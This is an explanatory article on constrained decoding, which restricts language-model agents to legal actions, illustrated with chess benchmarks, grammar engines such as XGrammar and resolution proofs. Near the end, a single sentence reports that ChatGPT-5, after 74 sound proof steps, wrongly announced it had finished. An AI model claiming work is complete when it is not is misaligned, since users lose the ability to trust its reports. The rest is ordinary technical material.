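# Restricting language-model agents to legal actions through constrained decoding

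## How a language-model agent chooses a move, and how it comes to break the rules

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, chooses actions in an environment such as a game, a database or a web browser. Many of these environments have exact rules about which actions are possible at a given moment, but nothing in the way the model produces text prevents it from proposing an action the rules forbid. Constrained decoding, one of several ways to prevent this, restricts the model at every step to text that can still become a permitted action. Most of the examples below come from chess, because a short program can check whether a move is legal and strong chess engines can grade the moves.

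### From a prompt to a written move

Language models work in tokens, units of text that are often pieces of words. A chess move such as "Rxc7" (rook captures on the square c7) may take up two, three or four of them. Given a prompt, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that sum to one:

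$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the most probable tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. The program around the network then picks one token. It can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or choose greedily, taking the most probable token every time (usually called "temperature 0"). In *Logically Constrained Decoding*, Ma and Hu (2025) write the procedure as a loop: compute the probabilities, sample a token, append it to the text, and repeat until the model produces a token that marks the end.

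Suppose White's rook can legally move to b7 or capture on c7, but cannot reach e7. The model has just written "R" and has three possible continuations, with illustrative logits of 2 for "xe", 1 for "xc" and 0 for "b". At $T = 1$, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding picks "xe", although no legal move begins with "Rxe". Sampling makes the same error about two times in three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the error more likely, raising the probability of "xe" to 0.87. A lower temperature reduces randomness, which helps only when the most probable continuation is legal.

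The probability of a complete move is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{Rxc7}) = p(\text{R}) \cdot p(\text{xc} \mid \text{R}) \cdot p(\text{7} \mid \text{Rxc})$$

Neither formula includes the rules of chess. What the model has learned about legality can only raise or lower logits, and softmax never reduces a probability to zero. Under plain sampling, every illegal move therefore has some chance of appearing, however small.

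### The agent loop and the rule engine

A separate program, the rule engine, contains the rules, keeps track of the environment's current state, and computes which actions that state permits. These actions form the legal action set, written $L(s)$ for state $s$. An action $a$ is legal in state $s$ exactly when $a \in L(s)$. Every move changes the state, so the engine must recompute the set each turn.

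The state can also contain more than a player sees on the board. In chess, it includes whether each side may still castle and whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, which is allowed only on the move immediately after an opposing pawn's double step. Two boards with the same pieces on the same squares can therefore have different legal action sets. Ma and Hu point out that Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code for chess positions, records this information.

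In a typical turn, a controlling program describes the state in a prompt, the model writes its answer, and a parser looks for an action in the text. The rule engine then either carries out the action and updates the state, or rejects it. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly richer version of this setup to test more than 50 models. On each turn, the model can call commands to get the current board, list the legal moves, or make a move. A proxy program passes these commands to the chess environment. The model has ten exchanges to make its move and three attempts in each exchange to give a valid command, and it forfeits the game if it runs out of either.

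Many models failed in this loop even though they could get the list of legal moves with one command. Kolasani and colleagues found that, against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to deliver a valid action in time. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, lost 24.4% this way. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and the figures combine several kinds of failure that need to be separated.

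### Malformed, illegal and bad moves

Ma and Hu describe a casual game that gives an example of each. ChatGPT-5 played White against Stockfish 17.1, a chess engine far stronger than any human. ChatGPT-5 played the opening well but stumbled somewhat in the middle of the game. By White's 30th move, its rook was on a7, in the same row as a black bishop on c7, a black rook on e7 and the black king on f7. ChatGPT-5 tried to play Rxe7+, taking the black rook and giving check. The move was illegal because a rook can't jump over other pieces, and the bishop on c7 was in the way.

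White had 23 legal moves in that position, nine of them with the rook. Rxe7+ was an **illegal** move because it is readable chess notation but is not in $L(s)$.

A **malformed** answer is text that the parser cannot read as an action, such as "I'll take the rook". If the parser expects standard algebraic notation, "a7c7" is also malformed, even though it is the legal capture on c7 in another common notation. Whether an answer is malformed depends on the agreed format, not on the position on the board.

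Rxc7, capturing the bishop, was readable and legal, but it would have been a **bad** move. Black's rook on e7 would recapture, and White would have given up a rook for a less valuable bishop. Some moves are worse than others, and measuring how bad a move is requires some way of evaluating it. Kolasani and colleagues use the thresholds of the chess site Lichess, under which a move is a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points or more. Game theory has a stricter definition for some bad choices. An action is dominated if some other available action does at least as well whatever the other players do, and does better in at least one case.

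The three faults vary fairly independently, so a single score obscures the differences between them. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports them separately for a model trained to imitate chess answers, on 100 positions. Every answer had the required format, 38% of the moves were legal, and 9% matched Stockfish's first choice. Further training raised the legal share to as much as 61%, but the match rate stayed at 9 to 10%. A move that differs from Stockfish's first choice can still be sound, so the match rate understates the share of decent moves. Other studies merge the categories. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), which tests language models on chess puzzles, counts an answer as a parse failure if it contains no readable move or if the move is illegal. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking what each one counted.

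### Breaking rules that the model has been given

ChatGPT-5 can almost certainly explain how a rook moves, although Ma and Hu did not ask it to. They read the illegal capture as a sign that it had lost track of the board. One casual game cannot establish that, but it is useful to distinguish knowing a rule from applying it correctly to the current position. Moving legally requires both, and a model can do the first without the second.

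*LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tests language models on Ludo, a race game in which each player rolls a die to move four pieces around a board and needs an exact roll to bring a piece home. Jain and Kumar wrote 480 board positions. Each prompt gave the rules, the board and the die roll, but not the list of legal moves, and the model had to answer with the number of a piece and a reason. The models ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token, so unlucky sampling could not explain their errors. A rule engine checked each answer. If the answer was invalid, the engine recorded the failure and substituted a random legal move.

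DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave invalid answers in less than 1% of positions. Qwen-Plus gave them in about 4%, Llama 4 Scout in 8% and Gemma 3 12B in 10%. Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest of the six models, gave them in about 40%. These figures count any output that was not a legal move, so they may include some malformed answers. All six models are older or smaller ones, well behind the frontier of late 2026.

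Failure rates varied widely between categories of position. Qwen-Plus made no invalid choices in most categories, but it made them in 43% of positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish, even though its prompt included the exact-roll rule. Qwen-2.5-7B made no invalid choices in three categories where the die showed a six. Jain and Kumar suggest that simpler decisions are easier for weak models. Another possible reason is that a six lets a piece leave its base as well as move along the track, so fewer answers are illegal.

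Chess tests the gap between having a rule and applying it more directly, because the rules stay the same while the familiarity of the position can vary. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared three sets of 500 positions: well-known openings, positions reached by random legal play, and positions with pieces placed at random. They tested three generations of GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest reasoning settings. Every model made illegal moves sharply more often as the positions became less familiar.

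This result probably arises because the models rely partly on resemblance to positions they have seen, which helps them less in unfamiliar positions. They cannot have lost track over a long game, because each prompt gave the complete position and asked for a single move. An agent's error rate in ordinary situations is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in unusual ones, where an illegal action may do the most harm.

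### The newest models

For chess, a public leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, records the share of each model's moves that were legal on the first attempt, including for the frontier models of late 2026. The models play whole games against chess engines and each other. According to chessbenchllm, the prompt contains the position, the move history and the model's own earlier reasoning; a list of legal moves is not mentioned. After an illegal move the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

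| Model and reasoning setting | Moves legal on first attempt | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 99.8% | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 98.7% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 98.7% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 97.2% | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | 93.1% | 20 |

Four games are too few to say much about Claude Opus 5.5, and the differences near the top of the table may be noise. Reasoning before the move generally goes with fewer illegal attempts, as the two rows for GPT-5.5 suggest, but a model can make few illegal attempts without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model with no separate reasoning stage, reached 99.6% over 118 games, while the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 47.8% over 299.

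The best current models rarely break the rules of chess in ordinary games, but even rare errors add up over a long task. If each move had an independent 99.5% chance of being legal, a player making 40 moves would have a probability of $1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$ of attempting at least one illegal move. At 98.7% per move, that probability rises to about 0.41. Independence is a simplification, since Pleiss and colleagues' results suggest that errors cluster in unfamiliar positions, but the calculation shows why a small error rate per move can matter in an agent that acts hundreds of times.

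Ma and Hu, by contrast, tested nine small models that anyone can download and run, each with at most 32 billion parameters. The models played 900 games against Stockfish with no constraints on their output and no room to write out their reasoning. They attempted an illegal move in 897 of those games, after about five moves on average.

Frontier models now make bad moves more often than illegal ones. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort on 1,000 positions from human games. Its first move was a mistake in 13.2% of them, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's best move. On the leaderboard, 1.3% of moves were illegal at the first attempt. The two tests used different positions and prompts, so the comparison is only rough.

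### Three places to enforce the rules

A designer can enforce legal actions at three points. While the model writes, masking can set the probability of disallowed next tokens to zero and rescale the rest. Before the model chooses, the rule engine can compute the set of legal actions and have the model pick one from that list. After the model answers freely, a validator outside the model can accept or reject the finished move. Supporters of these approaches disagree about what each one guarantees, whether it distorts the model's preferences among legal moves, whether constraining the output worsens the model's reasoning, and how much legality matters when a legal move can still lose the game.

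## The case for blocking illegal tokens as the move is written

The strictest way to keep an agent within the rules is to mask every token that could not lead to a legal move, so that the agent cannot write an illegal one. Ma and Hu defend this approach as efficient. A short conventional program can apply the rules of chess without error, so they see little point in training a neural network to do the same. They compare this with propositional satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false statements can all hold at once. Existing solvers routinely handle instances with millions of variables, while a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on such problems scales poorly.

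Masking also needs no change to the trained network, and it produces a legal move in one pass, whereas an agent that checks its moves afterwards may have to generate a second or third answer. Ma and Hu call the method "minimally invasive", a phrase from earlier work on constrained decoding. At each step, every legal continuation stays possible and the allowed tokens keep the same relative probabilities, although the relative probabilities of complete moves can still change.

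### Writing one move under a mask

Suppose the rule engine lists exactly three legal moves for White: knight to f3 (Nf3), knight to d2 (Nd2) and rook to d1 (Rd1). Suppose also, for now, that every character is a separate token.

The program first arranges the moves in a prefix tree, or trie, in which moves that begin with the same characters share a branch:

```
start
├── N
│   ├── f ── 3    (Nf3)
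│   └── d ── 2    (Nd2)
└── R
    └── d ── 1    (Rd1)
```

To find the allowed tokens, the program follows the partial move from the start of the tree and lists the branches that come next. Before anything is written, the allowed tokens are "N" and "R". Say the model gives "N" a probability of 0.6, "R" 0.2 and "B" (for bishop) 0.2. The mask removes "B" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8, which raises "N" to 0.75 and "R" to 0.25. That sum is called the feasible mass, the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at this step.

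The program now samples a token. If it draws "N", it moves to the "N" point in the tree, where the allowed tokens are "f" and "d". Suppose the model gives "c" a probability of 0.6, "f" 0.3 and "d" 0.1. Without a mask, the program would probably write a move such as Nc3, which is illegal here. With the mask, "f" rises to 0.75 and "d" to 0.25. If the program draws "f", the only allowed token is "3", so its probability becomes 1, however low it was before masking. After "Nf3", the only allowed token is the marker that ends the answer.

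After the move and the opponent's reply, the rule engine supplies a new list and the program builds a new tree from it.

Over the whole procedure, Nf3 has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, Nd2 has about 0.19, and Rd1 has 0.25. These add up to one, so illegal moves have zero probability.

The tree matters because a move's legality depends on the combination of its characters. A simpler filter might allow "N" or "R" in the first place, "d" or "f" in the second, and "1", "2" or "3" in the third. It would admit twelve strings, nine of them illegal, such as Nd1 and Rf3.

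In the notation of the softmax formula, with $z_v$ as the logit of token $v$ and $A$ as the set of allowed tokens, masking gives each allowed token the probability

$$q_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{z_w}}$$

at temperature 1, and gives every other token zero. XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, a documentation page for a widely used masking engine, describes how this works in practice. The engine supplies one bit for each token in the vocabulary. Wherever the bit marks a token as disallowed, the program sets the token's logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero.

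Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, state the rule for any set $L$ of permitted texts. After the partial text $u$, a token is allowed exactly when $u$ followed by that token begins some text in $L$. The end marker is allowed exactly when $u$ is itself in $L$. Castling shows why the end marker needs its own condition. Chess players write kingside castling as O-O and queenside castling as O-O-O. If both are legal, a model that has written "O-O" may stop or continue with another hyphen.

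Any answer the model finishes under this procedure is a legal move, provided that the rule engine's list is correct. The text starts empty, and every legal move begins with the empty text. Each allowed token then extends the text so that it is still the beginning of at least one legal move. The model can end its answer only when the text is a complete legal move.

### What a fixed grammar can and cannot express

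Masking needs a description of the permitted text. The simplest common kind is a regular expression, a pattern that text either matches or does not. Many chess moves fit a pattern of a letter for the piece, a letter from a to h and a digit from 1 to 8. With five piece letters, this pattern matches 320 strings, including Nf3.

A simple machine called a deterministic finite automaton can check any such pattern. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the standard definition. The machine has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and character. A text matches if reading it character by character leads from the start state to an accepting state. A prefix tree is one such automaton. Its states are the points in the tree, and its accepting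 states are the complete moves.

A finite automaton remembers nothing except its current state, so it cannot check that brackets match when they may be nested to any depth. A context-free grammar can. It consists of rules for replacing symbols with text or with other symbols, and a rule may refer to itself. For example, the two rules

$$S \to aSb \qquad S \to \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty text, produce exactly the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The matching machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack on which it can store what it still has to close. Engines use such grammars for JSON, a format with nested brackets in which agents often write their calls to other programs.

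Neither kind of description can specify which chess moves are legal if the designer has to write it before the game. Nf3 may be legal in one position and illegal in another, perhaps because White already has a pawn on f3. A fixed grammar either permits the string "Nf3" or forbids it, so it must be wrong in one of the two positions. A more powerful grammar would not help, because the three characters contain no information about the board.

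In principle, an automaton could track the position by reading the whole game from the first move, because, as Ma and Hu point out, the state of a chess game is finite. But the automaton would need a separate state for every possible position, far too many to write down. A rule engine avoids this by storing only the current position.

Once the engine has done this, the grammar for a single turn can be very simple:

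$$S \to \text{Nf3} \mid \text{Nd2} \mid \text{Rd1}$$

where the vertical bar means "or". Any finite list of strings is a regular language, so even a finite automaton can enforce it. The chess knowledge is all in the engine, and the program must rebuild the grammar on every turn.

Other tasks have the same structure. Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, wrote grammars for 14 language-processing tasks and found that 13 of them needed a grammar that depended on the input. One was entity disambiguation, in which a model decides what a name refers to. In a sentence about electricity, for example, the model should match "DC" to the catalogue entry "Direct current". A grammar built for that sentence can limit the model to a few dozen plausible entries, whereas a fixed grammar must permit the whole catalogue, about 470,000 entries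 in one of their examples.

Ma and Hu go further and treat the parser in ordinary constrained decoding as a very limited rule engine. The parser updates a state after every token and uses it to find the next allowed tokens. A designer can therefore replace it with an engine that has a richer state, such as a chessboard, and leave the rest of the loop as it is. The need to judge unfinished text limits this idea. Checking whether a finished computer program does its job can be hard, and masking also requires checking whether a half-written program can still become one that does. In chess, the engine avoids this problem by listing every legal move.

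### When a token covers several characters

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens of different lengths. A model might write Nf3 as "N" and "f3", as "Nf" and "3", or as a single token, while the rule engine lists moves only as characters. A mask that compared tokens with single characters would block "f3" after "N", although it completes a legal move. Checking only the first character of each token would let the illegal "f6" through.

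The solution is to test whole tokens. From the current point in the tree, the program follows a token's characters one at a time and allows the token only if every character has a branch. If the vocabulary contained all the tokens below, the results for the three-move example would be:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | N, Nf, Nf3, Nd, Nd2, R, Rd, Rd1 | Ne, Nd1, Rf |
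| N | f, f3, d, d2 | f6, d1 |
| Nd | 2 | 1, 2d |

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* expresses the same test for any finite automaton:

$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $q$ is the current state, and $\delta^*(q, w)$ is the state the automaton reaches from $q$ after reading all the characters of token $w$. The set $Q_{\text{live}}$ contains the live states, from which the automaton can still reach an accepting state.

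This test accepts every way of dividing a legal move into tokens. Earlier methods had more trouble with the mismatch. Geng and colleagues converted the text in their grammar rules into tokens beforehand, and found that a tokenizer could divide three opening brackets in a row in several ways. They added spaces so that each bracket became a separate token, but called the fix unprincipled because it relied on a particular tokenizer.

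Ma and Hu had to settle similar details for nine models. They allowed a space before or after a move but not inside it, so " Nf4" passed and "N f4" did not. They also checked by hand how each family of models split legal moves and proof steps into tokens, and found no token that spanned two of the stages their engine tracked. A designer would have to repeat this check for a model with a different vocabulary.

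### From action masks to today's engines

Masking was common in game-playing agents before anyone used it to make language models play chess. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. The network typically assigns a logit to every action the game ever allows, although only a few are possible at a given moment. One list of these actions for the computer game Dota 2 had 1,837,080 entries.

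Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate the mask with four actions whose logits are all equal, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the third is invalid, replacing its logit with a very large negative number reduces its probability to practically zero and raises the others to about 0.33. The network scores whole actions, so it needs only one mask and no prefix tree.

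Huang and Ontañón then compared masking with the usual alternative, a penalty for every invalid action. They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. Larger maps have more invalid actions, because the agent must pick out its own units among all the squares. When masks limited which units the agents could command and attack, they reached the target score of 40 on every map. With penalties, they reached it on the smallest map under the best of four settings, but scored no more than 1 on the larger maps. Most of their random attempts were invalid, so they rarely found a reward to learn from.

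The agents came to depend on the mask, though. When Huang and Ontañón removed it after training, the average score on the largest map fell to about 17, and the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. One likely reason is that a masked action receives no gradient, the signal that adjusts the network during learning, so the network never learns to avoid that action. This matters little if the rule engine will always be available, but the mask then has to stay in place permanently.

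Language models raise a different problem because they write an action one token at a time. According to Geng and colleagues, earlier researchers had enforced constraints on text with finite automata and prefix trees, which took considerable engineering effort. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) uses a parser to check text as the model writes it and reject tokens that cannot continue a valid query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. With PICARD, T5 language models that had been only passable at translating questions into SQL achieved the best results then known on two benchmarks.

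Two papers from 2023 made the technique more general. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) described the method behind the Outlines library, which works out in advance which tokens each state of an automaton allows. Geng and colleagues proposed grammars as a common format for describing the outputs of many tasks, so that a user could write a grammar and leave the masking to a general program. On the tasks they tested, models constrained by a grammar did substantially better than the same models unconstrained, and sometimes better than models trained for the task.

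Current engines also have to handle answers that are only partly constrained, such as when an agent explains its next step in prose and then calls a tool in a strict format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine that scans the text for tags that open a tool call. When a tag appears, the engine enforces that tool's grammar until the call is complete, then lets the model write freely again. A chess agent could use the same mechanism to reason in prose and have illegal tokens masked only while it writes its final move.

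### The cost of computing a mask

The simplest way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, but with tens of thousands of tokens this can slow the model down considerably. Willard and Louf avoid the repeated work by building an index of the allowed tokens for each state. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that finding the allowed tokens then takes constant time on average, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The index takes up memory, about 50 megabytes for a slightly extended Python grammar.

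An index for a context-free grammar is harder to build, because whether a token is allowed can depend on what is on the stack. XGrammar (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by sorting tokens in advance. Li and colleagues explain that it stores, for each state, the tokens that are always allowed and those that are always forbidden. During generation, it checks only the rest, which are usually few.

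This preparation is worthwhile when many requests use the same grammar. A list of legal chess moves is valid for only one turn, and the tools available to an agent can likewise change from one request to the next. Li and colleagues tested reuse with 100 requests, each given its own random selection from a pool of 1,908 tools. No complete grammar could be reused, but many of the smaller structures within the grammars could. With 100 tools per request, about 80% of these structures had appeared before, and with 500 tools, about 96% had.

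XGrammar-2 stores these parts separately and prepares others only when the model reaches them. It took about 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar for a set of tool calls, compared with more than 1,000 for the first XGrammar. In complete runs with four small models, constrained generation took at most 6% longer than unconstrained generation. These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that rebuilding a grammar for each request no longer has to be slow.

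Postponing the preparation makes each mask slower to produce. In a separate test on a large collection of JSON formats, a basic version of Li and colleagues' engine took almost 5 seconds to prepare a grammar and 46 microseconds to produce each mask. Preparing parts on demand cut the preparation time to 0.6 seconds but raised the time per mask to 722 microseconds. Then adding the store of shared parts and a compact way to represent repetition cut these times to about 5 milliseconds and 126 microseconds.

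The way a designer writes a grammar can also affect how much computation masking takes. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always produce the same masks but may need very different amounts of work. In their example, one grammar for all strings of a's and b's adds a letter at a time and needs constant work per token. Another joins shorter strings, so it can build the same string in many ways. An engine that records all of them needs work proportional to the square of the text's length at every token.

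A list of chess moves avoids most of these difficulties. Thirty legal moves of at most seven characters give a tree with no more than about 210 points besides the start. The program can list the few strings that begin at the current point and look each one up in the vocabulary, without testing the other tokens.

### Ma and Hu's chess games

Ma and Hu ran 900 games against Stockfish with a mask, in addition to their 900 without one. The nine models came from five families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini and Ministral. With and without the mask, each model played 20 games at each of five difficulty settings, half as White and half as Black. Ma and Hu told the model that it was a chess grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard algebraic notation. The prompt contained the moves played so far but no board or list of legal moves. Ma and Hu limited each answer to ten tokens and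 sampled at temperature 1.

| How the game ended | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| Model checkmated | 3 | 898 |
| Draw | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **900** | **900** |

The mask eliminated all illegal moves, as it should if the program has no errors. All but two of the masked games ended in checkmate, and those two were drawn because the same position occurred five times. The models won no games, and they lost faster at the stronger settings. Ma and Hu were testing legality rather than playing strength, and they acknowledge that the models would probably have played better with room to reason.

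The unmasked models may be somewhat better at following the rules than the figure of 897 suggests. Ma and Hu accepted only moves in standard algebraic notation, so their count of illegal moves may include malformed answers. A single failure also ended the game, whereas many real agents get another try. The experiment compares masking only with no protection, so it doesn't show how much masking would improve on giving the model a list of legal moves or checking each move and allowing retries.

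The benefit should also be smaller for the best current models, which rarely attempt an illegal move. Ma and Hu could not test this on the leading commercial models, because the method requires access to the token probabilities during decoding. Where masking is possible, XGrammar recommends also describing the required output in the prompt. The mask affects only the choice of token, but a good prompt can make the model favour permitted tokens before the mask is applied.

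### Proofs in which every step must be sound

Ma and Hu's second experiment was on logical proofs, where the legal steps change after every line the model writes. The proofs use clauses, which are lists of conditions of which at least one must hold. In the paper's notation, (1 + -3) means that statement 1 is true or statement 3 is false. The only kind of step is resolution, which combines a clause containing a statement with one containing its negation. For example, (1 + 2) and (-1 + 3) give (2 + 3), because statement 2 must be true if statement 1 is false, and statement 3 must be true if statement 1 is true. A proof succeeds when it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so the starting assumptions must contradict one another.

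The rule engine lists every clause that one resolution step can produce, and the mask allows only text that spells one of them. Given (1), (-1 + 2) and (-2), the possible results are (2) and (-1). The model must begin with an opening bracket and continue with either "2" or a minus sign. After the minus sign, only "1" can follow. When the clause is complete, the engine adds it to the available clauses and computes the possible steps again. The models could also write unconstrained reasoning on separate comment lines.

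The task was to prove the pigeonhole principle for small $n$, i.e. that $n + 1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. Each model made 50 attempts at the one-hole case with and without a mask, and the same for the two-hole case.

With one hole, a proof needs only two steps before the empty clause, and many of the models found it without masking. With two holes, no unmasked model produced a correct proof, while all nine masked models succeeded every time. Ma and Hu also tried the problem informally on two commercial models, and ChatGPT-5 solved it but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

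The rise from 0% to 100% does not show that the models had become good at finding proofs. Every permitted step is valid, even if it is useless. Ma and Hu note that their engine can also rule out repeated clauses and clauses that are always true. The two-hole problem has six statements, and each can appear in a clause as true, as false or not at all, so there are at most $3^6 = 729$ different clauses. If repeats are ruled out, any sequence of permitted steps must eventually reach the empty clause, though perhaps not within the 1,000-token limit. Ma and Hu did not test a program that picked permitted steps at random, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the models' choices.

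With three holes, each unmasked model failed in all 20 attempts. In another informal test, ChatGPT-5 made 74 sound steps and then wrongly announced that it had finished. For the masked models, the problem was that the number of possible steps grew too large for the engine to list. Ma and Hu completed the proof with Qwen2.5-7B only after they changed the mask to make the model stop as soon as it had written a valid clause. This change is sensible because a longer clause would be a weaker conclusion, but it also removes legal steps from the model's options, so the method was no longer minimally invasive.

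Even with this change, the engine slowed down as the proofs grew. Qwen2.5-7B produced 24.7 tokens per second on the shortest three-hole proof, which had 126 clauses, and 5.5 on the longest, which had 627. Every new clause can combine with any earlier one, so the number of possible pairs rises from about 7,900 with 126 clauses to about 196,000 with 627. Chess does not have this problem, because a typical position has only a few dozen legal moves and the list does not keep growing during the game.

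## The case for having the model pick from a list of legal moves

Once the rule engine has listed the legal moves, the program can show the model the list and have it pick one instead of writing out a move. In chess, this is one choice among a few dozen moves, whereas masking needs a new prefix tree every turn and a new mask for every token. In *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making*, Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in wireless networks, where a controller repeatedly picks from a limited set of actions, such as which antenna to use. They consider text generation an indirect way to choose, because other software must still parse the answer, check it and turn it into an action.

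A list also gives the model more information before it commits to a move. In the earlier masking example, the model chose "N" while favouring Nc3, which was illegal. With the list, it could have compared Nf3, Nd2 and Rd1 first. A designer can put the same list in a masked model's prompt, but that model is then choosing from a list too, and differs only in the form of its answer.

The model can choose a move in three ways. It can answer with the move's number, the program can compute the probability the model assigns to the full text of each move, or a decision model can return a probability for every move at once.

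### Answering with a number

Suppose the prompt lists "1. Nf3", "2. Nd2" and "3. Rd1" and ends with "Answer:". The program masks every token except "1", "2" and "3". Before masking, the model might give these tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.4 to tokens that might begin an explanation. Rescaling then raises the three probabilities to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Each move is chosen with a single token, so these are also the probabilities of the three moves.

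Numbering the moves does not by itself keep the model within the rules. The models in LudoBench also answered with a number, but without a mask, and some gave many invalid answers.

Longer lists need carefully chosen labels. If the model writes "12" as two tokens, then "1" is both a complete answer and the start of "10" to "19", and the program needs the same end-marker rule as for castling. Labels that are all single tokens avoid this. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, use the letters A, B and so on, and their program reads the probabilities of all the letters without sampling one. Apart from a small trained correction, the probability of option $k$ among $K$ options is

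$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j \cdot z}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the prompt, and $w_k$ contains the weights that turn $z$ into a logit for the $k$-th letter. This is the softmax formula again, summed over only the available letters.

Labels mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to connect "2" with Nd2, which it doesn't have to do when it writes the move. An option's place in the list may also affect the answer.

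### Scoring the full text of every move

The program can avoid labels by asking how likely the model would be to write each move in full. It appends each legal move to the prompt in turn and reads the probabilities of that move's tokens. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward for a computer, so programs usually add their logarithms, which ranks the moves in the same order. For a move $a$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a prompt $x$, the score is

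$$\text{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The program plays the highest-scoring move. If it converts the scores back into probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, it gets the model's own probability distribution over the legal moves, which masking can distort.

Long moves are at a disadvantage, because a probability is never above 1 and each extra token can therefore only lower the score. Suppose a model splits Rd1 into two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and Nbxd2 (the knight on the b-file captures on d2) into four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6:

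| Move | Probability of full text | Sum of logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rd1 | 0.120 | −2.12 | −1.06 |
| Nbxd2 | 0.108 | −2.23 | −0.56 |

Rd1 has the higher sum, although the model gave every token of Nbxd2 a higher probability than either token of Rd1. The sum is correct, since the model would write Rd1 slightly more often, but it depends on the wording as well as the move. The "b" is there only because another knight could also capture on d2, and it has no bearing on whether the capture is good. The problem is worse for commands in ordinary language, because "open the small wooden door" will usually score below "open door" even if both do the same thing.

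A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\text{score}_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \log P(a \mid x)$$

Nbxd2 now wins, as the last column shows. But ending in tokens that are easy to predict can raise an option's average. Take exd8=Q, in which a pawn captures on the last row and becomes a queen. A model may give the opening "exd" a probability of only 0.1 but each of the next three tokens 0.99, because a pawn that reaches the last row must be promoted and players nearly always choose a queen. The full text has a probability of about 0.097 and an average log of −0.58. If Kf2 consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, its full text has a probability of 0.25 but an average log of −0.69. Length normalisation therefore picks exd8=Q, although the model is more than twice as likely to write Kf2. The result also depends on how the tokenizer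 divides each move.

Neither version of the score is right for every task. In chess, move lengths differ little, so the plain sum is easier to defend. When commands differ greatly in length, a designer may prefer to give each option a one-token label.

### Decision models

A decision model receives the options as part of its input and returns a probability for each without writing any text. Developers also call it a "System One model", a name that *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) traces to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2).

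Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, a benchmark for these models, define the input as a state $s$, a question $q$ and a set of options $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_K\}$. The model returns a probability for each option, with

$$p(c_k \mid s, q, C) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid s, q, C) = 1$$

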